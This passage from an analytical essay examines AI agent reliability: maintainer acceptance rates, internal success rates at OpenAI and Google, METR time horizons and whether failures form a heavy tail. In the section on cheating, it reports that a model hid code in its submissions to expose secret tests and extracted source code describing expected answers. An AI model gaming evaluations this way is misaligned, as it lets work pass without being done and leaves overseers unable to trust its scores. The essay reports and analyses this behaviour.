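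Maintainers would accept only about half the changes from an agent that passed every test, which is 0.3 nines of reliability. They also reject some changes written by people, so not every rejection counts against the agents. But the finding makes a high benchmark score much weaker evidence that an agent can work unsupervised.

Untidy code is not evidence for a heavy tail, because it is a common fault and a developer can collect thousands of examples in an afternoon. Conventions are closer to the tail, because each project has its own, as each neighbourhood did in Rodney Brooks's account of Cambridgeport. Unlike a car in Cambridgeport, however, an agent can read the project's code and guidelines before it starts.

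### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has begun to publish how well its agents do its researchers' work. In November 2026, the agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

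*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures from OpenAI and Google with METR's trend. Naam extended the trend to September 2026 using a general index of AI ability and got an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes.

His 26.7 hours looks too long, since a fifth of METR's latest 50 percent horizon is about eight hours. That is still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and Naam found similar gaps of 33 and 41 times when he compared the same models on both measures. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the lags calculated above are too short for real work, perhaps by years.

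Some of the gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could finish, whereas METR tries to include only tasks with a known solution. This is one of several objections Naam answers. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to complete 89 percent of the others to score 80 percent overall, and its measured 80 percent horizon would be far shorter. Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, which has published less.

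If an agent succeeds on 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours and 80 percent of tasks that take 12 minutes, its success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. By METR's formula, its 50 percent horizon would be about two hours and its 99 percent horizon about three seconds, though the three-second figure isn't a credible measurement. Task length evidently explains only a small part of why the agent fails. The kind of task, such as checking a training run or writing inference code, explains a good deal more.

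In these figures, agents fail at some kinds of work three or four times as often as at others, so their error rate isn't uniform. The figures don't show a heavy tail either. Like Uber's cars in 2017, an agent that fails at three-quarters of the tasks of one common kind has more ordinary failures than its developers can study. There may also be a tail of rare failures, but it will become visible only as the common ones disappear. OpenAI's agents are moving in that direction. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that they were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often.

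Researchers use the agents despite these failures. OpenAI said its agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The researchers still choose the priorities and judge the results, so a failed attempt takes up computing time and some of their attention.

### Cheating, misread instructions and poor judgment

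Some failures of the most capable agents have little to do with task difficulty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one case the agent hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the agent's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts.

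Cheating of this kind is a single tendency that appears in many tasks, not a heavy tail of unrelated failures. A newer model cheated more than its predecessors, so the tendency did not fade as models improved. Cheating would also defeat some of the checks that make retries worthwhile, because an agent that can find the hidden tests can pass them without doing the work.

The same month, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Occasional misreadings that differ from task to task are the closest parallel in METR's reports to edge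 cases in driving. But even a perfect score on 38 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 8 percent, so the test was too small to detect rare failures or rule them out.

By November METR had added tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They failed every time at designing useful tests, whereas a system with a long-tail problem fails only in rare cases. The models hadn't yet reached 90% reliability on that kind of work, and METR's time horizons for software tasks are little help in predicting when they will.
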